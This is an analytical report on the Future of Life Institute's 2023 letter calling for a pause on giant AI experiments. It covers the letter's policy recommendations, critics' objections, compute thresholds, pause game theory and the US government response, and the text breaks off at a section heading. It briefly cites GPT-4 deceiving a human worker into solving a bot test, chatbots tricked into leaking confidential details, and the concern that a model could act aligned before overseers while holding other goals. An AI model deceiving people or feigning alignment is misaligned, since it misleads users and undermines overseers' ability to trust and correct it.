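# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 Pause Letter and Its Policy Recommendations

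## The letter, the policy paper and Washington in spring 2023

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest language model from the company OpenAI and could answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures and heavy press coverage. On 12 April FLI followed it with *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a fourteen-page paper for governments, which it revised a week later. The paper makes seven recommendations, ranging from independent audits of AI models to public funding for safety research.

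In the letter, FLI asked companies to stop, and governments to step in if the companies would not. It wrote the policy paper for governments and meant the recommendations to hold "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", so governments could still adopt them if the pause failed.

Later in 2023 the White House and several senators took up ideas that overlap with FLI's seven recommendations, but this does not establish that FLI influenced them. FLI said its recommendations largely reflected what AI policy experts already agreed on, and it took its design for a national AI agency from a proposal published in 2021.

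### FLI and the months before the letter

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and FLI's president at the time of the letter; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. The organisation works on technologies that could do harm on a very large scale, chiefly AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It circulated an earlier open letter, on AI safety research, in 2015. In 2017 it published the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines named after the Californian conference centre where AI researchers discussed them. The pause letter quotes those principles in its opening lines.

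Elon Musk funded FLI's first grants to academic researchers with a $10 million donation in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. He has not been its main funder since 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes Buterin as its largest donor "by far", with no role in its decisions. Tallinn has also given money and sits on the five-member board. FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across almost all tasks. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

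The letter followed a few months of unusually fast AI development. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in the company, and rivals hurried to launch similar products. In early March 2023 an unknown person leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected users. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Its "system card", a document on the model's risks, described GPT-4 deceiving a human freelancer into solving an online test designed to keep bots out. FLI justified its proposals by citing the leak, the deception and news that technology companies were cutting their AI ethics staff.

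### What the letter asked for

FLI started from the premise that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive" at general tasks and that nobody was managing the change with suitable care. It wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It then asked four "Should we" questions, about letting machines flood information channels with propaganda, automating all jobs including the fulfilling ones, developing nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and risking the loss of control over civilisation. The systems of 2023 could cause some of these harms, while others were speculative, and FLI did not rank them. Its objection in all four cases was that "unelected tech leaders" should not be making the decision.

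In the letter, FLI argued that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger justification required where the possible effects are larger. It cited a recent OpenAI statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their use of computing power. FLI responded, "That point is now."

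The letter called on all laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and should include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and outside experts to audit compliance. The protocols were meant to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. In a footnote, FLI cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but these set a much weaker standard, requiring only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems, and only the largest new training runs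 would stop. People soon disputed whether six months could achieve anything and how anyone would check compliance.

The letter ends with a list of measures that developers should help policymakers put in place. FLI asked for

- new and capable regulatory authorities for AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- provenance and watermarking systems, both to tell real content from synthetic content and to trace leaked models;
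- a system of auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would bring.

### Drafting, leak and signatures

FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI nonprofits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

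Musk's involvement attracted suspicion because of his history with OpenAI. He co-founded the company in 2015, left its board in 2018 and had lately been criticising its commercial turn (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Tegmark denied any attempt to hold OpenAI back and told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Reuters first described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". Given the size of Buterin's gift, FLI seems unlikely to have been financially dependent on Musk in 2023. Still, his name at the top of the list shaped how people read the letter.

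The letter is dated 22 March but became public on Tuesday 28 March, after someone shared the embargoed text on social media. FLI's online form evidently published names before anyone had checked them. Brandon Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, were both near the top of the list before the embargo lifted, so Altman appeared to be calling for a halt to his own company's work. Aguirre confirmed to Gorrell that both signatures were fake and wrote that FLI had tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. Vice also found that impostors had signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones while it caught up on checking.

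This backlog probably explains why the early counts disagree so much. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, put the number of names at more than 1,000, and Kahn put it at more than 1,100 a few hours later. On 31 March Reuters reported more than 1,800. The same day, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, told FLI's subscribers that over 30,000 people had signed. The policy paper, two weeks later, gives "over 20,000". The lower April figure suggests that FLI had rejected many submissions or had yet to check them. A 5 May PDF of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives 27,565, and the web page had reached 31,810 by August 2026, so most of the growth came in the first six weeks.

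The verified names at the top of the list included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist John Hopfield, an inventor of early neural networks. Three of them worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, including Krakovna, the FLI co-founder. Nobody from OpenAI had signed when the letter came out. Some signatories had reservations, which FLI staff acknowledged. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, wrote after signing that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called the letter imperfect but right in spirit. The list is better evidence of worry about the speed of AI development than of support for the particular pause FLI proposed.

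### The seven recommendations

In the policy paper the Future of Life Institute turned most of its closing list into proposals for law. They come in this order:

1. Governments should require independent audits of general-purpose models, of models trained with large amounts of computing power, and of systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Accredited auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before a developer could deploy them.
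2. Governments should make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. High-volume suppliers of the hardware, and companies that rent out computing power over the internet, would have to carry out know-your-customer checks, which means verifying who is buying or renting.
3. Each country should set up a capable AI agency. FLI followed a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek, in which the agency decides which advanced systems fall under its oversight, orders assessments of their impact and acts on the risks it finds.
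4. Developers of general-purpose systems, and of systems for critical functions, should face strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not they were careless.
5. Governments should require watermarks in AI models: hidden marks in a model's parameters or behaviour by which its owner can recognise a stolen copy and go after the person who leaked it.
6. Governments should spend significantly more on technical safety research. If they build national AI laboratories, at least 25% of the resources should go to safety projects.
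7. Governments should fund research and standards for content provenance, evidence of where a text, image or recording came from. They should also pass laws that make chatbots disclose that they are machines, and rules on loyalty and care for AI systems that advise people.

The two lists match closely, with a few changes. The letter covers watermarks for synthetic content and for leaked models in a single item. FLI rightly split this item in the paper, since marking an image as artificial and identifying a stolen model are different problems that need different techniques. It dropped the letter's call for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, though it still warns in the paper's introduction that AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions. No recommendation in the paper deals with unemployment or elections as such. The paper also adds rules on chatbots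 that quietly favour an advertiser's product or stand in for a lawyer or financial adviser.

Some items were also much stronger in the policy paper than in the letter. The letter's "oversight and tracking" of computing power became a condition on using it, and "liability" became strict liability. People who signed the letter in March had not necessarily endorsed either change.

Neither the letter nor the policy paper uses the word "licensing" for anything FLI wanted from governments. In the paper, the word refers only to the export licences that the US Commerce Department already required for advanced chips bound for certain destinations. Two of the recommendations come close to licensing, which would forbid a developer to train or release a model without a government's permission. Certification before deployment would work much like a permit, except that private auditors would issue it.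 The rule on computing power would require a developer to complete a risk assessment, though FLI did not specify that an official must approve the result. But FLI also wanted chips that could alert regulators to "unauthorized" training runs, which implies that someone would have to authorise them. By 25 October 2023, FLI was using the word itself, in a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice titled "AI Licensing for a Better Future".

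### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The pause and the recommendation on computing power both need a way to decide which models count as powerful. Kahn noticed on the first day that the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested in its FAQ that a pause could cover training runs above some amount of computation.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer predicts a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Each repetition takes many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training takes more compute when a model has more parameters or learns from more text.

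In 2023 the models trained with the most compute were, broadly, the most capable. The Future of Life Institute claimed only that compute "largely correlates" with capability and with the size of the risks. Compute also suited rules that apply before training, when there is no model to test, because a developer can calculate it from the chips it plans to use and how long it plans to run them. Computing power is also easier for governments to observe than talent, data or algorithms. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies make or own such chips in large numbers.

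Training compute was a flawed stand-in for capability from the beginning. OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so a pause defined by compute would have had to start from an outsider's estimate. FLI used an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about 700% more compute than the next largest model. The link between compute and capability also changes over time. FLI itself expected better algorithms to reduce the resources that training requires, and as that happens, models that the drafters would have wanted to cover fall below a fixed threshold.

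### Washington's side

Very little federal law bound AI developers when the policy paper appeared. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but the Future of Life Institute objected that a company could use it and still "accept" the risks it created for everyone else. Export controls on chips, in place since October 2022, did not restrict training runs inside the United States. Other plans were at an early stage. A task force created by Congress had proposed a shared national computing resource for researchers, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had announced legislation for a commission that would work towards a regulatory agency. In the week of the letter, an advocacy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The group's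 president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter.

Four federal initiatives followed between July and December 2023, and most of the later history of FLI's recommendations runs through them.

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on AI safety, security and labelling. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments created no new legal duties, and Congress did not turn them into law.

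President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has given the president. A later president can revoke it without Congress's approval, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a short outline for an AI law, in September 2023. The outline carried some weight because they led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, but it had no legal force and Congress has not enacted it.

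Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Senators heard from company executives, researchers and campaigners, including FLI. The forums had no power to make decisions, but they led to a policy "roadmap" that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024 to advise Senate committees.

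This report uses four grades for how far the pause and each recommendation got in Washington. An idea is *raised* when federal officials discuss it, for instance in a hearing or at one of Schumer's forums. It is *proposed* when it appears in a bill or a draft rule, *adopted* when the government makes it binding or the parties formally agree to it, and *in force* if it is operating in December 2026. Where Washington took up a weaker version of what FLI wanted, such as a voluntary audit instead of a mandatory one, the grade applies to the weaker version. Adopted measures can lapse, as with Executive Order 14110. Everything the order required on its own authority counts as adopted, but none of it has been in force on that authority since January 2025.

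## The six-month pause: how it was meant to work and the case against it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the laboratories to stop training voluntarily and resume once shared safety protocols were in place. If they did not stop, governments were to impose a moratorium. In its FAQ, FLI said that the call concerned only "a very small pool of actors", because few companies could train anything beyond GPT-4. It left most other details open.

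The proposal's largest gap is verification. FLI wanted a "verifiable" pause but did not say who would inspect what. The most practical check in 2023 was probably on the chips needed for the training runs it wanted paused. But a company could use the same chips to run existing models for customers or to train smaller, permitted ones. An inspector who only counted chips could not tell whether the company had stopped, so the inspector would also need records of what the chips were doing.

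FLI did not say which governments should act if the laboratories refused, under what powers, or how long they should wait. The day after the letter came out, Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a conference that people were talking about pulling the plug, "but I'm not sure there is a single plug," according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023).

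FLI also did not make clear what would end the pause. It was to last at least six months, until the protocols were ready, but FLI did not say whether training could resume in month seven if they were unfinished, or who would judge whether a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Developers were far from able to meet that standard in 2023. When Stuart Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of an early study of GPT-4, whether the model had developed internal goals of its own, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

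### What counted as "more powerful than GPT-4"

Sam Altman made the best-known complaint about vagueness at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event on 13 April, where he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, so the pause would not have interrupted any such run at OpenAI, the company most people thought it was aimed at. Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that she also found the letter's wording unclear.

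FLI used three different measures for the pause. The letter said "more powerful", which suggests a test of what a system can do. The FAQ said "larger", which suggests a count of parameters, and then proposed a limit on training compute. A small model trained on a great deal of text could fall under a parameter limit but over a compute limit. A ban on training has to apply before there is a model to test, so only a limit on parameters or compute could have worked.

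Critics had already begun to doubt that size would stay a good guide. Altman said in April that "the era where it's gonna be these giant models" was ending and that developers would improve models in other ways (Meyer, 2023). *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) similarly argued that the main gains in usefulness now came from connecting models to each other and to other software. Developers were also compressing models. A four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA ran on a 2020 laptop and was in the same class as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

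These doubts matter less than they seem to for a six-month pause. A compute limit would have missed new products built on existing models, but FLI never meant to stop those. Better training methods would probably not have weakened the limit much in six months. The more immediate problem was that OpenAI, which Altman led, had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, though it was best placed to do so. FLI could still have named a figure based on outside estimates, and this would have improved the letter.

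### Why a laboratory would not stop alone

FLI believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. An example from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, shows how both can be true. Two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to pause or train a more powerful model. The numbers in the table are invented, and only their order matters. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

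| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A trains** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both laboratories prefer a joint pause (a payoff of 3 each) to a race (1 each), because a race leaves them less time for safety work. But if A expects B to pause, A gets 4 by training, because it gains a lead, and only 3 by pausing. If A expects B to train, A gets 1 by training and 0 by pausing and falling behind. Training is the better choice for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both train and get 1 each instead of 3.

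Verification can make pausing a better choice than cheating. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheating laboratory early with probability *p*, and that the other laboratory then resumes training, so that both get the race payoff of 1. A laboratory that secretly trains while the other pauses now expects 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than the 3 it gets from pausing whenever *p* is above one third. If a government also fined the cheat an amount worth 2, the threshold would drop to one fifth. Inspection does not have to be perfect, but it has to be quick enough that the cheat gains no lasting lead.

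Even good inspection does not guarantee a pause. If *p* is one half, a laboratory does best to pause if it expects its rival to pause, but to train if it expects its rival to train (a payoff of 1 against 0.5). Both pausing and both training are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each laboratory expects of the other. This is a reason for FLI to insist on a public pause by all key actors, backed by a government moratorium. The problem is harder with five or six laboratories, because a single refusal may restart the race.

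All of this depends on the laboratories wanting a joint pause, and some of their senior people plainly did not. If a company thinks a race is better than a pause, only a government could make it stop, because inspections and promises would not change its decision.

### What early signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. The two were MIT students and did the study for a course. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every other early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions. They spoke at length with 21 signatories, and the others answered written questions. The respondents included retired and active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

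Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and none was confident that it was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, signed although he doubted that anyone who did so "would actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University signed although he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

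People signed the letter mostly to send a message. Struckman and Kupiec found that signatories all considered the pace of development too fast and wanted to slow it. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful, while others hoped to get regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop, which is the problem in the table above.

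Most respondents did not share the fear of catastrophe expressed in the letter either. They talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. A minority went much further than FLI. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity.

The sample is small and people chose whether to reply, so the study cannot show what tens of thousands of later signatories thought. It also leaves out everyone who read the letter and declined to sign. But it covers many of the experts whose names gave the letter its credibility, and the pause itself had surprisingly little support among them as a practical plan. FLI came close to conceding this in its FAQ, where it wrote that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that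 the proposed pause could "help channel the political will".

### Present harms

The letter's first citation was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell all criticised the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter asserted a set of priorities that benefited FLI's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

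Kapoor and Narayanan set out this objection in the most detail. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, work and safety were among the main risks, but thought that in each case it had picked the speculative version over the one already hurting people:

- FLI warned of floods of propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that writing false text is easy and spreading it is the hard part. They worried more about people relying on models that make mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.
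- FLI warned of machines taking all the jobs. They pointed to companies that built image generators from artists' work without paying for it, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT.
- FLI warned of losing control of civilisation. They pointed to chatbots that users had already tricked into revealing confidential details, and to the damage hackers could do once such systems had access to people's email and other software.

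Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that FLI was helping the companies it wanted to restrain. By describing the models as extraordinarily powerful, they said, FLI advertised them and gave companies a reason to keep the details secret from outside researchers. They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules tailored to each use.

The Future of Life Institute replied that it took present harms seriously and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". It listed other measures it supported, including the EU's AI Act and Federal Trade Commission action against misleading claims about AI.

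The critics were right that the pause could not have helped the artists or the readers of CNET, because it would have left every existing product on sale. Their claim that the letter drew attention away from those people is much harder to establish. Struckman and Kupiec's respondents signed a letter about catastrophic risk largely out of concern about misinformation, jobs and corporate power, which suggests that one public warning can serve several causes. Several items on FLI's closing list, such as audits and liability, would also apply to present harms. Calling the longer-term risks science fiction does not show that they can wait, particularly as AI has advanced much faster since 2023 than many of the letter's critics expected.

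### Too short, or a mistake altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for TIME, excerpted in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, he noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities and estimated that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He thought the first serious failure would kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He wrote that they should also be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

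If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a six-month pause is useful only as a start. Russell defended the shorter pause on different grounds in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*. He said that powerful technology had arrived before the rules for it, and that governments needed time to catch up. Six months is short for that too, but governments can at least begin.

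Even readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears disagreed about his proposal for airstrikes. Some compared it to enforcing limits on nuclear weapons. One reader, who put the risk of catastrophe below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" because bombing Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. The disagreement was largely about how likely disaster was, since someone who is nearly certain of extinction will accept dangers that seem senseless to someone who puts the chance at 20%.

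Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejected the pause at an online event on 7 April called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). According to the transcript in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism". He supported regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. Ng argued that a model better than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care, and that a pause would delay that help. He also thought that laboratories would not stop voluntarily in such a competitive business, and that it would be worse if governments imposed a pause.

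LeCun and Ng both thought it was too early to worry about losing control of AI. LeCun compared it to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. He expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades, but said they were nowhere near it yet, because no machine could learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager can. Ng thought getting there could take 30 or 50 years, so a six-month pause at the start would make little difference. Progress since then has made those timelines look much too long, which weakens this part of their case.

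Their point about products is stronger, and brings them closer to FLI than the event's title implies. Ng named more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding as constructive alternatives, and FLI had asked for most of these in the same letter. LeCun even described GPT-4 as product development, not research. They still disagree with FLI about whether a government should step in before training or before release. LeCun would deploy on a small scale and stop if real harm appeared, and Ng added that governments can make companies shut down their servers. Stopping a model this way works for a chatbot that runs only on a company's own computers, but not once copies of the model are in private hands, as LLaMA already was by March 2023, or if a model does damage inside the laboratory before release.

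### Rivals and China

Bill Gates, who co-founded OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, asked who exactly could stop and whether every country would agree. He said he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges" (Pringle, 2023, *'It won't solve the challenges'*). In May he opposed the pause again because of what "bad guys" could do with the technology (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually sides with large technology companies, warned that China would race ahead and argued that the United States should speed up.

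The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered that nobody "wins" by building a system they cannot control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The first answer persuades only people who already think the next models would be uncontrollable. The second is plausible for a country well behind, and the export controls on advanced chips made it more so. But if six months is too short for a determined rival to achieve much, FLI needed to explain how laboratories that distrusted each other could agree on and adopt a full set of safety protocols in the same time.

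FLI's reply does not address OpenAI's American competitors. The letter set the limit at GPT-4, so other companies could have trained models up to that level while OpenAI waited to train a more powerful one. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* makes this complaint and adds that many of the companies that would benefit employ signatories. FLI denied that helping competitors was a motive. The pause would still have helped them, but only modestly, since OpenAI was not training a successor and could have kept improving GPT-4.

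### Could a pause make things worse?

By September 2023, the argument had shifted to people who agreed that AI might be catastrophic. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a week-long written debate on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarised the debate and noted that nobody defended the simple six-month pause. Many participants had signed the letter, but Alexander described it as a compromise that people signed to support various stronger positions.

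The participants preferred different versions of a pause. Some wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study and the leading laboratory could use its lead time to work on safety. David Manheim wanted a pause that lasted until governments had set up a regulator. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Alexander wrote that most people also thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case a six-month pause would not stop anything.

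Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, gave three reasons to expect a pause to increase the danger from AI. It would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, push development into secret laboratories and less careful countries, and make a sudden jump in AI's abilities more likely once the pause ended.

On research, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, when people working on AI safety had no general-purpose models to test and produced theories that, in Belrose's view, mostly led nowhere. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that some of that early work had held up. The comparison seems weak for a six-month pause, because GPT-4 was eight days old on the date of the letter and researchers would still have had more to learn from it in September. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already well aligned, meaning it did what its makers intended. Others replied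 that a model can behave well in front of people who have power over it and still have different goals. The participants did not resolve this disagreement.

The second reason also depends on how long the pause lasts. Researchers might move abroad and companies might hide their work during a ten-year ban. They have much less reason to do so during a six-month pause, though the prospect of an extension could change that. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) thought an extension quite possible, since some temporary moratoriums on technology have become permanent bans.

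The third reason is what researchers call an overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up during a pause and becomes available all at once when it ends. FLI asked companies to stop large training runs but not to stop buying chips, and chip makers would have kept improving them. If better chips and bigger budgets together quadruple the largest training run a laboratory can afford each year, that maximum would double during a six-month pause (4^0.5 = 2).

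Under the pause, a laboratory that had planned to train one model with 1 unit of compute in April and another with 2 units in October would train only the second. By October it would have as much computing power as if it had never paused. It would lose the April model and what it would have learned from it, but the October model would not necessarily arrive much later.

The result is very different if the laboratory's budget stays fixed and only the chips improve. Belrose assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the trend from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, the same budget buys 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, but only 15% more after six months. For both cases, the table shows the largest training run the laboratory could afford after a pause as a multiple of the largest it could afford before.

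| Length of pause | Chip purchases continue (fourfold a year) | Fixed budget (doubling every 2.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.15 |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 16 | 1.7 |

Nearly all of the overhang from FLI's pause would have come from companies continuing to buy chips. They might have bought fewer, because investors could have held back during a moratorium and companies would have lost income from the models they did not train. Governments could also have raised the limit in stages after six months, though Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this carefully.

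The jump would probably have been small. Belrose argued in the same essay that AI normally improves gradually, because each increase in computing power brings less improvement than the last. By that reasoning, a doubling should produce a noticeably better model but not a sudden leap. The overhang is a serious objection to a long pause that stops training without restricting hardware. For a six-month pause, it mainly means that FLI would have gained less delay than it appeared to.

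### The Asilomar precedent

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, as a precedent for the pause. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments because they feared creating dangerous new microbes. In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, while keeping some experiments off limits. Biotechnology then flourished, which FLI took as evidence that pausing can speed up later progress.

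The proposed pause does resemble the 1974 halt, because in both cases experts asked their own field to stop one kind of experiment for a limited time while they worked out how to do it safely. The 1974 halt is also a counterexample to the fear that temporary moratoriums never end, and Barnett lists it among those that were quickly lifted.

Ng thought the comparison failed because the hazards were different. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, he said that the biologists had been working with monkey viruses that could plausibly have escaped and infected people, and that no government can switch off a pathogen. He approved of the rules they adopted, but he saw no realistic way for an AI system to escape human control within the next few decades. That part of his argument depends on long timelines, which now look doubtful.

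The differences in who had to agree, and on what, seem more damaging to FLI's case. Most of the biologists worked in universities on public money and were not yet selling products. The National Institutes of Health could make the rules that followed in 1976 a condition of its grants. In 2023 a few companies with billions of dollars at stake would have had to stop, and no agency had comparable power over them. The biologists also had a fairly clear idea of how to work safely, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. AI developers had no equivalent, so they would have had to both invent safety measures and agree on them during the pause.

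In a footnote to the letter, the Future of Life Institute listed four more technologies that society had paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline (DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. These are poor models for a six-month break. Barnett counts the American moratorium on gain-of-function research, which began in 2014, among those that were lifted, but the halt to eugenics was not meant to be temporary. Kapoor and Narayanan added that language models differ from cloning because they cost far less to build, the price was falling fast, and many people already knew how to build them.

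## What happened to the call for a pause after March 2023

The six months FLI had asked for ended on 22 September 2023. No leading laboratory had announced a pause, and neither the White House nor Congress had tried to impose one. Three years later the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, though on different terms.

### Washington's reaction in 2023

The Biden White House never took up the pause. On 30 March, two days after the letter became public, a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite halt. She laughed at the reporter's delivery and pointed to work already under way, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles from 2022. On 4 April, President Biden told his science advisers that companies should make sure their products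 were safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and President Biden dropped in. Harris told them that they had a legal and moral duty to make their products safe. That day the White House announced $140 million for seven research institutes, a public test of chatbots at a hackers' conference in August, and draft rules on how federal agencies use AI. None of this restricted the training of new models. The administration treated AI as a product to check before sale, much as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng had recommended in April.

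Senators discussed the pause on 16 May, when Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Altman testified that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. He repeated that the company was not training a successor, and said it had no plans to start on GPT-5 in the next six months. He asked what anyone would do after a six-month pause except pause again. He thought safety tests and audits mattered more than a fixed delay, and he proposed a licensing agency.

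Marcus was the only one of the three who had signed the letter. When Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, remarked that "nobody's pausing", Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems. Montgomery preferred to focus on regulation. Blumenthal warned that rivals abroad would carry on if Americans stopped.

A pause in training was raised in 2023, but no federal bill or executive order that year proposed one. Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but let them continue training.

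### The polls

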